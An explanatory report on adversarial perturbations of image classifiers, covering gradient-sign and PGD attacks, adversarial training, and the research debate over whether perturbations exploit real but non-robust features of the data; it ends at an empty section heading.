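# What adversarial perturbation studies reveal about how image classifiers fail

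## Image classifiers, adversarial perturbations and failure modes

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "fly" or "bee". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled photographs. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a picture, computed to make a classifier err without changing the label a person would give. Researchers have studied these perturbations since 2013, at first mainly as a security problem. In *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) argue that perturbations also reflect how a network reaches its decisions. It is less clear whether people can understand and use this information, for instance to predict which photographs a classifier will get wrong.

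### From pixels to class scores

A digital colour picture is a list of numbers. Each pixel has three, for red, green and blue, usually ranging from 0 to 255. A picture 32 pixels wide and 32 high therefore has 3,072 numbers, and a 224 by 224 picture, a common input size, has 150,528.

The network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer does a fairly simple calculation on what the earlier layers produced, using adjustable numbers called weights. The last layer gives one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. With two classes and logits of 2 and 1, the results are 0.73 and 0.27. The network predicts the class with the highest number.

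The loss measures how wrong a prediction is. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the softmax value for the correct class. In the example, it is about 0.31 if the first class is correct and 1.31 if the second is. Training adjusts the weights over many passes through the labelled pictures to reduce the average loss.

Two image datasets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, recur throughout this research. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues counted 14,197,122 ImageNet images under 21,841 concepts in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). In most papers, "ImageNet" means a subset from an annual competition, with 1,000 categories and one label per photograph. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) reports that the 2010 version had roughly 1.3 million training images and 50,000 validation images. It adds that many photographs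 contain several of the listed objects, so even a person would struggle to score perfectly. Some answers counted as errors therefore name an object that is in the picture. CIFAR-10, which Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton created, has 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship, truck), with 10,000 of them held back for testing.

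Computing a perturbation requires the gradient with respect to the image, which lists, for each pixel value, the rate at which a class score or the loss would change if that value changed very slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) starts with the easiest case, a score that is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The gradient is then the list of weights, which is the same for every picture. In a deep network, the gradient differs from picture to picture and is accurate only for small changes to the picture where it was computed. Training also uses gradients, but it holds the pictures fixed and computes how the loss changes with the weights.

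The gradient has one entry per pixel value, so it can be drawn as a picture. It measures exactly what the output is sensitive to, which can differ from anything a person would point at, so *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) is generous in describing the bright spots as the pixels the network is "looking at". *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) reports a photograph that a network labelled "reflex camera" with a softmax value of 0.9938, where most of the high-gradient pixels lay to the left of the camera or above it. *SmoothGrad* (2017) likewise calls the match with regions a person would pick out rough at best.

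### The 2013 discovery

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change r to an image x that would make a classifier assign a chosen wrong label l to x + r, with all pixel values still in the valid range. The exact minimum is generally too hard to compute, so they approximated it. On AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, they changed the predicted label of a series of correctly classified photographs to "ostrich". The changes were so faint that they had to magnify them tenfold to show them. The method worked on every sample they tried, in every network they studied.

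Random noise harms image classifiers far less than computed perturbations do. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The digits became hardly readable, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Computed changes about one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero, so the direction of the change matters far more than its size. Researchers disagree about why such directions exist. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) offers one recent account, which traces them to features that overlap inside the network.

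### The perturbation budget

A perturbation usually counts as small if it stays within a budget, written ε, which is the largest change allowed under a stated norm. A norm is a rule for reducing a list of changes to a single size. The most common in this field is the ℓ∞ norm, which is the size of the largest change to any single value. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a pixel value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Each value can change by at most about 3% of the brightness range, but all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture may change at once, each in its own direction.

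The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If every value of a CIFAR-10 picture changes by the full 8/255, the ℓ2 size is about 1.7; for a 224-by-224 picture it is about 12. Budgets in different norms, or ℓ2 budgets for pictures of different sizes, therefore cannot be compared directly.

The perturbation budget is a conventional proxy for the condition that a person's answer stays the same. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justified very small budgets by noting that ordinary image files discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range of pixel values, so a classifier should not respond to it. For large budgets, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, pointed out that changing each value by more than half the range is enough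 to turn the entire picture grey. Many budgets lie between these extremes, and a norm does not distinguish a faint change spread over the sky from an equally faint one across a face.

### One step, then many

The simplest way to use a budget is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and L the loss. ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, and "sign" keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. Every pixel value moves by the full ε, up where brightening raises the loss and down where darkening does. If the loss were linear in the pixels, no other change within the same ℓ∞ limit could raise it more. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label assigned by GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network of the time, with an ε of 0.007, equal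 to the smallest step in an 8-bit image file.

Real networks are only roughly straight over such distances, so a single large step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and consults the gradient again before each one:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

The superscript counts the steps, α is the step size, and the projection Π keeps the result within the budget. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale and seven steps of size 2, starting from a random point within the budget.

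In a single step with those settings, suppose one red value was 120 in the original picture and is now 127. Its gradient entry is +0.003, so brightening it raises the loss. The sign is +1, and the value goes up by 2 to 129. That is 9 away from the original, one more than the budget allows, so the projection sets it to 128. A blue value elsewhere was 40 and is now 37, with a gradient entry of −0.0001. The sign is −1, so the value drops to 35, which is within the allowed range of 32 to 48. Both values took a step of 2 before projection, although the blue value's gradient was thirty times weaker. All the other values are updated in the same way at the same time, and the next step begins with a new gradient.

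Mądry's group restarted projected gradient descent (PGD) from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no method relying on gradients alone would do much better, but this remains unproven. Because PGD can fail to find a perturbation that exists, a model's accuracy under PGD is an upper bound on its worst-case accuracy.

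As written, the update is untargeted. It raises the loss for the correct label without specifying which wrong label should replace it. A targeted attack replaces y with a chosen label and subtracts the step, which lowers the loss for that label. The 2013 perturbations that made a network classify images as ostriches were targeted. The distinction matters when interpreting the errors, because in a targeted attack the experimenter decides which wrong label the network gives.

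### Transfer and adversarial training

Perturbations computed on one network often fool others, which is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into halves and trained a network of the same design on each. Perturbations that fooled the first network on every test digit fooled the second on only 5.9%. When the researchers enlarged the perturbations to a standard deviation of 0.1, the figure rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size. The two networks shared no training images, so it is hard to dismiss the perturbations as accidents of one training run. An attacker who cannot inspect a model's weights can also exploit transfer by computing the perturbation on a substitute model.

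The main countermeasure is adversarial training. Instead of minimising the loss on the original pictures, it minimises the loss on the worst version of each picture within the budget:

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In practice, PGD handles the inner part. For each batch of pictures, the program computes perturbations against the current weights, updates the weights on the perturbed pictures, and repeats. The network's resistance depends on the strength of the inner attack. When Mądry's group trained with the one-step method at larger perturbation budgets, the networks fitted the narrow set of perturbations it produces and had no resistance to PGD.

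In their 2017 CIFAR-10 results, an adversarially trained model classified 87.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly, whereas ordinary training had brought the wider of their two architectures to 95.2%. The adversarially trained model's accuracy was 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack, 64.2% against perturbations transferred from an independently trained copy of the model, and 86.0% against those from an ordinarily trained copy. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that adversarial training can take up to fifty times as much computation as standard training, and that resistance under one norm may not carry over to another. Such models are a useful comparison for studying ordinary errors because they are much less vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. If their other errors stay the same, that vulnerability probably had little to do with those errors.

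### Failure modes

A person who wants to fix a classifier, or decide where not to use it, needs a description of the conditions under which it errs. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, give this a precise form. Let y be the correct class and z a description in words of what a picture shows. Then z picks out a failure when

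P(error | z, y) > P(error | y)

that is, when the error rate on pictures of the class that fit the description exceeds the error rate on the class as a whole. A second version counts only errors towards one particular wrong label. A failure mode, then, is a describable condition on images under which a classifier errs markedly more often than it does on that class in general. The comparison with the class is essential: if a network is poor at crayfish everywhere, "crayfish on a plate" is no discovery unless the plate makes things worse. "Markedly" matters too, since the bare inequality would admit a difference of a hundredth of a percentage point.

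Anyone with the image file and the model can confirm that a particular image plus particular noise is misclassified, but this result gives no reason to expect anything of the next photograph. Wiles and her co-authors found a more general failure in a standard ImageNet network, which misclassifies flies on flowers as bees. Their finding covers an unlimited number of future photographs. It also suggests that the flower may be the cause, and that more training pictures of flies on flowers could help.

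A perturbation can be forced to fit the definition by taking z to be "a photograph altered by up to 8/255 in a direction computed from this network's gradient". The error rate of a standard network rises enormously under this condition. But this z describes a procedure rather than anything in the scene, and the condition hardly ever holds unless someone has run the computation.

Every kind of evidence about a classifier's errors can be judged by whether a person can describe the cause, whether that description predicts errors on new images, and how often the conditions that produce the errors arise in ordinary use. These criteria are this report's own, not a published standard, but they are based on how researchers test their findings.

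A complete mathematical explanation of an error may still not identify anything a person could describe. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model, one of the simplest kinds, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. For that model, the sign method gives the most damaging ℓ∞ perturbation exactly, and it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. But they reported that a human observer would not readily connect the perturbation's pattern with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

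The second question helps rule out explanations that fit only the errors they were based on. Wiles and colleagues generated new images from each description and measured the error rate again. For some descriptions, they repeated the check with other image generators and with photographs from Google Images. A description that passes can predict errors even if it doesn't fully explain their cause. The method can show that a failure exists but, as they acknowledge, it can't show that a model has no remaining failures.

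The third question, how often such inputs appear, has been open from the start, and Szegedy et al. admitted in 2013 that they had no deep understanding of it. The answer can change how much a finding matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that a classifier errs on 5% of all fly photographs and on 20% of those with the fly on a flower. The flower condition accounts for 40% of the errors on flies if one fly photograph in ten shows a flower, but only 0.4% if one in a thousand does. Artificial test pictures can badly misrepresent how common a condition is. Wiles et al. cite an estimate that one crayfish in 10,000 is blue, but when they prompted their generator for realistic photographs of crayfish, 9% of the pictures they inspected had a blue one.

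## Training experiments that test whether perturbations carry class information

A perturbation that changes a network's answer from "dog" to "frog" may exploit a quirk of that one network, or it may add something that real frog photographs contain but people do not notice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tried to distinguish these possibilities by training new networks on altered pictures and testing them on unaltered ones. Other researchers have since reproduced the main result but disagree about what it means.

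### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues use the word "feature" for any function f that turns a picture into a single number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if this average is clearly above zero:

E[ y · f(x) ]

E stands for the average over pictures x and their labels. The product is positive when the feature and the label have the same sign, so a high average means that the feature predicts the label. A feature is robustly useful if a second average also stays above zero:

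E[ inf over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ]

Here "inf" means the lowest value that any perturbation δ within the budget can produce.

Suppose one feature responds to the outline of a truck and has a usefulness of 0.8, while another responds to a faint texture and has a usefulness of 0.6. The worst allowed perturbation lowers these values by 0.2 for the outline and 1.5 for the texture, leaving a robust usefulness of 0.6 and −0.9. The texture is a non-robust feature because it predicts the label on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong class. Ordinary training does not penalise this fragility.

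### A training set rebuilt from an adversarially trained model

The first construction tries to remove non-robust features from the training data. Ilyas and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, enough to change every pixel value by about 2.3 on the 0–255 scale. They treated the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer as its features, because the last layer computes the class scores from those outputs alone.

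Call those outputs g(x). For each training picture x, say a ship, the researchers picked another training picture at random, say a frog. They altered the frog picture over 1,000 gradient steps to minimise

‖ g(x′) − g(x) ‖₂

where x′ is the altered picture. The finished picture gives nearly the same second-to-last-layer outputs as the ship, and they labelled it "ship". Whatever remains of the frog has no link with the label on average, because they chose the starting pictures without regard to class. They then trained a new network on the rebuilt pictures in the ordinary way and tested it on the original CIFAR-10 test set.

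| Training method and data | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy at ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Accuracy at ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, pictures rebuilt from the adversarially trained model | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, pictures rebuilt from a standard model | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

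Ordinary training on images rebuilt from a robust model gave a new network considerable resistance to attack. Images rebuilt from a standard model gave none, so the rebuilding procedure itself does not explain the effect. The effect also held when the new network's architecture differed from that of the model used to rebuild the images, which makes it unlikely that the images simply encode that model's weights. Attacks of up to 2,500 PGD steps lowered accuracy by no more than two percentage points.

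The construction assumes that the gradient steps leave all other features unchanged. This is hard to check, and later tests cast doubt on it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used AutoAttack, a set of attacks less likely than PGD to overstate a model's resistance, on networks trained on rebuilt CIFAR-10 pictures. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, they report that one such network had an accuracy of 12.37% under AutoAttack and 14.35% under PGD.

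Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found a similar shortfall. Against perturbations of size 3/255, their network trained on rebuilt pictures had an accuracy of 42.2%, compared with 3.7% for a standard network and 83.2% for an adversarially trained one. At 8/255, its accuracy fell to 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. When they used the network trained on the rebuilt pictures to rebuild the pictures again, the results looked much more like those rebuilt from a standard model. They conclude that the first rebuilt set still contained non-robust features. If they are right, the procedure reduces a network's reliance on such features without removing them from the data.

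### Training on wrong labels

The second construction is a more direct test of what a perturbation contains. It starts with a CIFAR-10 training picture, such as a cat, and a class chosen at random, such as "ship". PGD perturbs the picture, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, so that a standard network classifies it as a ship, and the picture is then labeled "ship". The rest of the training set is treated the same way. To a person, the result looks like ordinary pictures with random labels. A new network is trained from scratch on these pictures, then tested on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

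Ilyas and colleagues' new network correctly classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 10% for random guessing. In the same experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a subset that groups ImageNet categories into nine kinds of animal, accuracy was 87.9%.

This is surprising because the perturbations were almost the only thing in the training pictures that matched the labels. If the perturbation towards "ship" had been a meaningless pattern that happened to change the first network's output, the second network could still have learned to label pictures containing that pattern as ships. But unaltered photographs of ships would not contain it, so the second network would have classified them no better than chance. Its success suggests that perturbations towards "ship" contain patterns that also occur in real ship photographs.

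A perturbation towards "ship" might also strengthen visible, robust ship features very slightly, and the new network might learn from those instead. Ilyas and colleagues cite a measurement by Gabriel Goh showing that such leakage can produce a small amount of accuracy. Their second version of the experiment guards against this by labelling every image as the next class on the list, so all cats become "deer" and all dogs become "frog". The visible content then predicts the training label perfectly but gives the wrong answer on the test set, so a network that relied on it would call an ordinary cat a deer and score close to zero.

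The network trained on shifted labels scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10. It gave the shifted answer, such as "deer" for a cat, on only 16.2% of test pictures, so it had learned more from the faint perturbations than from the visible objects. Its 64.4% score on Restricted ImageNet is harder to interpret because the nine groups differ greatly in size. "Dog" covers 118 of the 203 ImageNet categories used, so a network that always answered "dog" would be right 58% of the time on pictures drawn evenly from those categories.

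The researchers also computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained model, whose answers seldom change under such small perturbations. With shifted labels, the new network scored 5.8% on the correct labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, as expected if it could learn only from the visible content. With random labels it scored 25.2%, well above chance. Some visible information probably leaks into the random-label version, so the 43.7% is better evidence than the more often quoted 63.3%. The researchers also tested those two networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set, to check for overfitting to the much-used original. The shifted-label network scored 44% and the random-label network 55%.

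The experiment also suggests why perturbations transfer between networks. If two networks learn the same non-robust features from similar data, a perturbation that manipulates those features should fool both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the shifted-label pictures. The original network's perturbations most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these pictures.

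Other studies have reproduced the basic result. Crawford and colleagues obtained 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with shifted ones on CIFAR-10. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the random-label version on five sets of small medical images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, the new network reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of 59.24%, compared with 11% for guessing. They did not report a shifted-label version, so leakage could account for part of that figure.

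### Perturbations that teach a new network nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that the result depends on how one computes the perturbation. He published the work as one of several invited responses to Ilyas and colleagues, who replied to each. His method attacks one network while keeping a group of similar networks correct. He trained ten further networks from different random starting weights, and at each step moved the picture in the direction

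−( ∇ₓ L(f, x, target) + average over i of ∇ₓ L(fᵢ, x, y) )

where f is the network under attack, the fᵢ are the other ten, and y is the correct label. The first term pushes f towards the target class. The second pushes the others towards the correct class, which cancels most of what the networks have in common.

These perturbations still fooled the attacked network about 99% of the time. Nakkiran then tested them on newly trained networks and repeated the shifted-label experiment on CIFAR-10.

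| Perturbations | Transfer to a new network | Correct labels after training on shifted labels | Shifted labels after the same training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary PGD, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-transferring, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new network learned nothing from the non-transferring perturbations that helped it classify real photographs. It learned to match the visible content of the images to the shifted labels. A perturbation can therefore fool a classifier without containing any pattern that predicts the class.

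Nakkiran also built a toy problem in which vulnerability arises without any fragile pattern in the data. Each picture is all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear rule would withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel value. He trained a network on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 then flipped its classification of almost every test picture. The network had been robust after one pass through the data, before it fitted the wrong labels.

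In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such perturbations exist. They had claimed only that non-robust features are partly responsible for the vulnerability, and a network that uses those features will be vulnerable even if it has no other faults. They also thought the new result strengthened the link with transfer, since removing transfer had also removed the learnable content.

One part of the reply is less convincing. They argued that if PGD added only a small trace of non-robust features, the new network should mainly follow the visible content, whereas theirs followed the faint patterns more, by 43.7% to 16.2%. In Nakkiran's own ℓ∞ run with ordinary PGD, the network followed the visible content more, by 40.4% to 23.7%. He used a smaller network, a different norm and fewer steps, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show that the relative strength of the faint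 and visible patterns varies with the set-up.

Neither experiment measures how often an ordinary attack relies on shared patterns. Crawford and colleagues estimated this by training four more copies of each attacked network from different random starting weights. If a perturbation changes the copies' average output about as much as replacing the picture with a real one from the target class would, they count it as manipulating features of the data. If the copies' output barely changes, they call the perturbation an "adversarial bug". On CIFAR-10, when a bug was defined as causing less than a tenth of that change, bugs made up 39.6% of successful perturbations at an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255, the usual budget for this dataset. By this measure, non-robust features account for nearly all successes at the usual budget.

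The two kinds also respond differently to small changes to the picture. Crawford and colleagues applied the same random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training. Pictures with ordinary PGD perturbations kept their wrong target label 95.1% of the time, while 85.7% of those with Nakkiran-style perturbations went back to the original label. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights whose loss changes little when the weights change, cut the share of bugs at 3/255 from 39.6% to 16.2%. It did not make the data features any harder to manipulate, which suggests that bugs and manipulable data features are separate weaknesses.

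Their measure treats a reaction shared by several networks as the sign of a real data feature, so it would wrongly count a pattern that predicts the class as a bug if only one of the five networks had learned it. Other accounts start from the network's internals. For example, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to the way networks pack features together.

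### Trouble with the definition

The experiments can be sound even if the definition of a non-robust feature is flawed. Nakkiran called the definition vacuous because it counts any function of an image as a feature. For every robust feature, we can then define a non-robust feature that agrees with it on all real images and differs only on images very close to them. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features under this definition, so we learn nothing about a dataset by saying it has them.

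Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, reached a related problem by working with linear features, where one can calculate everything. A linear feature is a weighted sum of pixel values, with weights a, divided by its standard deviation over the data, s. Its robust usefulness under an ℓ2 budget of ε is

E[ y · f(x) ] − ε · ‖a‖₂ / s

The first term is ordinary usefulness. The second is the furthest a perturbation can push the feature, relative to how much the feature varies between real pictures. A feature that hardly varies in real pictures is therefore easy to push far outside its normal range.

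Goh measured the usefulness and robustness of a standard set of linear features computed from CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs. The features that respond to fine detail were both less useful and less robust than the others. None of the features was clearly both useful and non-robust, so he built two with both properties.

For one, he added many fragile features that each predict the label only weakly. If they are sufficiently uncorrelated, their sum predicts the label well but is still fragile. This is close to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. For the other, he mixed a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the robust feature has a usefulness of 0.8 that barely changes under attack, while the useless one has a usefulness of 0 that an attacker can lower by 5. Mixing them equally and rescaling gives a feature with a usefulness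 of about 0.57 and a robust usefulness of about −3. This mixture meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, although all its usefulness comes from the robust feature.

Ilyas and colleagues conceded the point about the definition but argued that the shifted-label experiment excludes such mixtures. Perturbing a mixed feature would change only its useless part. The useful part would still indicate the original class, so the new network would learn to associate it with the wrong label and fail on the test set. Goh had already noted that the experiment makes this distinction. This is a good reason to trust the experiment more than the formula. Goh described finding a short definition that makes the same distinction as an open problem.

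### Overlap with patterns people can see

The word "non-robust" covers at least two possibilities. A network might respond to an artefact of the dataset unrelated to the object, or to a small part of something a person would recognise, such as the texture of a dog's nose. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) looked for the second, which they call entanglement.

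Following Ilyas and colleagues, researchers trained networks on perturbed pictures with random or shifted labels, so that the networks should learn only non-robust features. They then tested these networks on pictures rebuilt from adversarially trained models, in which only robust features should be useful. If the two kinds of feature had nothing in common, the networks should perform no better than chance.

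On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, the random-label network scored between 21.4% and 23.4% on the sets built from adversarially trained models. The shifted-label network, the control for leakage, scored between 11.1% and 14.3%. On the nine-group ImageNet subset, the shifted-label network scored higher, between 21.8% and 24.4%, where Springer and colleagues put chance at 11.1%. They consider even its small margins over chance on CIFAR-10 meaningful, because learning any visible content should have pushed its score below chance.

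Crawford and colleagues' later finding weakens this argument. If rebuilt pictures still contain non-robust features, a network could use them to score a few points above chance. Crawford and colleagues cite the 2021 work to support their view that robust features consist partly of non-robust ones, which would explain why rebuilding robust features also brings back non-robust ones. Some entanglement is therefore plausible, but the CIFAR-10 figures don't show that it accounts for most of what perturbations exploit.

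Springer and colleagues also predicted that if robust features are more alike across networks than non-robust ones, as they hypothesized, perturbations computed on a slightly robust model should transfer better. On CIFAR-10, adversarially training the source model with an ℓ2 budget of about 1/16 slightly raised the success of untargeted perturbations against other networks. It greatly raised the success of targeted ones, which had rarely transferred from a standard model.

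### Other training methods

All the experiments so far trained networks to predict labels. Li and colleagues argued that a truly useful feature should also help under training methods that do not use labels. They compared supervised training with three such methods. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same picture. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion models learn to restore pictures from noise.

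They built robust and non-robust versions of two datasets with Ilyas and colleagues' first construction and trained networks on them with each of the four methods. They fitted a linear classifier on top of each network and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with the original pictures. A ratio of 1 would mean nothing useful was missing. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.645 with supervised training but only 0.141 with diffusion models and 0.074 with contrastive learning.

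Perturbations likewise transferred well between three architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one training method rather than "real" features.

The measurements seem sound, but the conclusion depends on what "real" should mean. The non-robust features in the main comparison came from networks trained with labels, so it is not very surprising that methods without labels made less use of them. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by also extracting non-robust features from the label-free networks, but these did not carry over to other methods either. Still, a feature can predict a photograph's class even if most training methods ignore it. Li and colleagues' work does narrow the claim, because the features that perturbations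 exploit depend on both the photographs and what the network learned to do with them.

### Prediction without description

None of these experiments produced a description of a pattern, such as "flies on flowers". A network can learn to recognise ships from the relabelled pictures, but a person sees only cats and trucks with the wrong labels. Nakkiran guessed that a perturbation from "dog" towards "plane" might make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against blue sky. He used this guess to explain his method and did not test it. Pictures computed from adversarially trained models are easier to recognise, but those models rely much less on the patterns these experiments studied.

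The experiments also do not link non-robust features to particular errors on ordinary photographs, where the features mostly help. In Mouton and colleagues' comparison, a network that could use these features reached 88.55% accuracy on unaltered PathMNIST images, while an adversarially trained one reached 76.08%. When the researchers degraded the images with changes such as blur, noise and altered contrast, the first network's accuracy fell to 24.89% and the adversarially trained network's to 45.78%. These figures are averages over whole test sets, so they do not identify any failure mode.

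Researchers disagree about whether people could describe the patterns. Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, no explanation of its decisions can be both faithful to the model and meaningful to a person. Springer and colleagues are more hopeful, because a pattern could be a fragment of something people recognize, such as a dog's nose. Both groups based their arguments on the accuracy of networks and did not ask people to identify the patterns.

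## Theory and small models: why a faint perturbation changes the prediction

The relabelling experiments suggest that many perturbations contain patterns found in real photographs, but they do not explain how a change of about 3% in each pixel value can outweigh everything else in the picture. Researchers have studied this in simplified networks, where they can calculate the effect of every input.

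### How small changes add up

The simplest case is a score that is a weighted sum of the pixel values. The sign method moves each value in line with the sign of its weight, which raises the score by

ε · ( |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ| )

which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote this as εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute weight. The budget is the same for a larger picture, but the shift in the score grows with n.

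Random noise of the same size shifts the score much less than the aligned perturbation does. Suppose a 224 by 224 picture has n = 150,528 values and all the weights have the same size m. If noise moves each value up or down by ε at random, about half of the changes raise the score and half lower it, so the average effect is zero. The typical effect (the standard deviation) is εm√n. The aligned perturbation shifts the score √n times as far, or about 388 times. With a budget of 8/255 and a weight size of 0.001, chosen for illustration, the aligned change is 4.7 and the typical random one is 0.012. For a CIFAR-10 picture, the ratio is about 55.

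The size of the weights affects the aligned shift but not the ratio. If the weights shrank in proportion as the number of inputs grew, the aligned shift would be no larger for a large image than for a small one. Whether a shift of 4.7 changes the prediction also depends on how far ahead the correct class was. The arithmetic shows how a network can be vulnerable, but researchers still have to test whether a particular network is.

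Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with random noise of ±0.25 added to pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, then attacked it using the sign method with the same limit on pixel changes. It misclassified 86.2% of the perturbed digits, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Adversarial training cut the error rate to 17.9%. Random noise almost never lines up with the network's weights, so training on it does little to protect against perturbations that do.

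"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that deep networks share linear models' vulnerability to small perturbations because engineers choose nearly linear components, which are easier to train. The most common is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. But the paper also notes that a deep network, unlike a linear model, can in principle keep its output constant around each training picture and still separate the classes. On this view, the vulnerability comes from how people build and train networks, and a different training method might remove it. The linear account does not explain why training produces the particular weights it does.

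### A theorem about untrained networks

Some of the sensitivity exists before training. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied convolutional networks, which apply the same small sets of weights at every position in a picture. Their network has random weights and produces a single number, whose sign decides between two classes. For any fixed input with values between −1 and 1, one step along the gradient flips the sign with probability at least 0.95, and the length of the step does not grow with the size of the picture.

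If all 150,528 values of a picture had size 1, its ℓ2 length would be about 388. A step of length 1 would be 1/388 of that, an average change of roughly 0.0026 per value. The actual step length is a constant that depends on the number of layers and other details of the network. The theorem does not give its value, so it can't be used to calculate a perturbation budget for a real classifier. Daniely and Mehalel show, however, that the distance shrinks with picture size about as fast as it could.

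Their proof sketch, which follows the gradient continuously rather than in one step, rests on three facts that hold with high probability:

- The output has size at most a.
- The gradient at the starting picture has length at least C.
- Anywhere within a distance 2a/C of that picture, the gradient differs from its starting value by at most C/3.

The gradient therefore has length at least 2C/3 throughout this region. Following it downhill for a distance of 2a/C lowers the output by at least 4a/3. The output started no higher than a, so it ends below zero.

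Earlier theorems covered fully connected networks, in which every unit takes every number in the previous layer as input. An earlier result for convolutional networks needed a larger perturbation and gave no way to find it. The 2026 theorem assumes that the number of layers is fixed, that the layers don't widen much from one to the next, and that the activation function is smooth, which excludes the ReLU. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that a similar proof would work for the ReLU.

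The assumption of random weights matters more for interpretation. An untrained network has learned nothing about cats or ships, so a perturbation computed on it cannot reflect learned information about them. High dimension and ordinary architecture are enough to make an output fragile, but the theorem can't explain the class information that the relabelling experiments found in perturbations computed on trained networks.

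### Features that share directions

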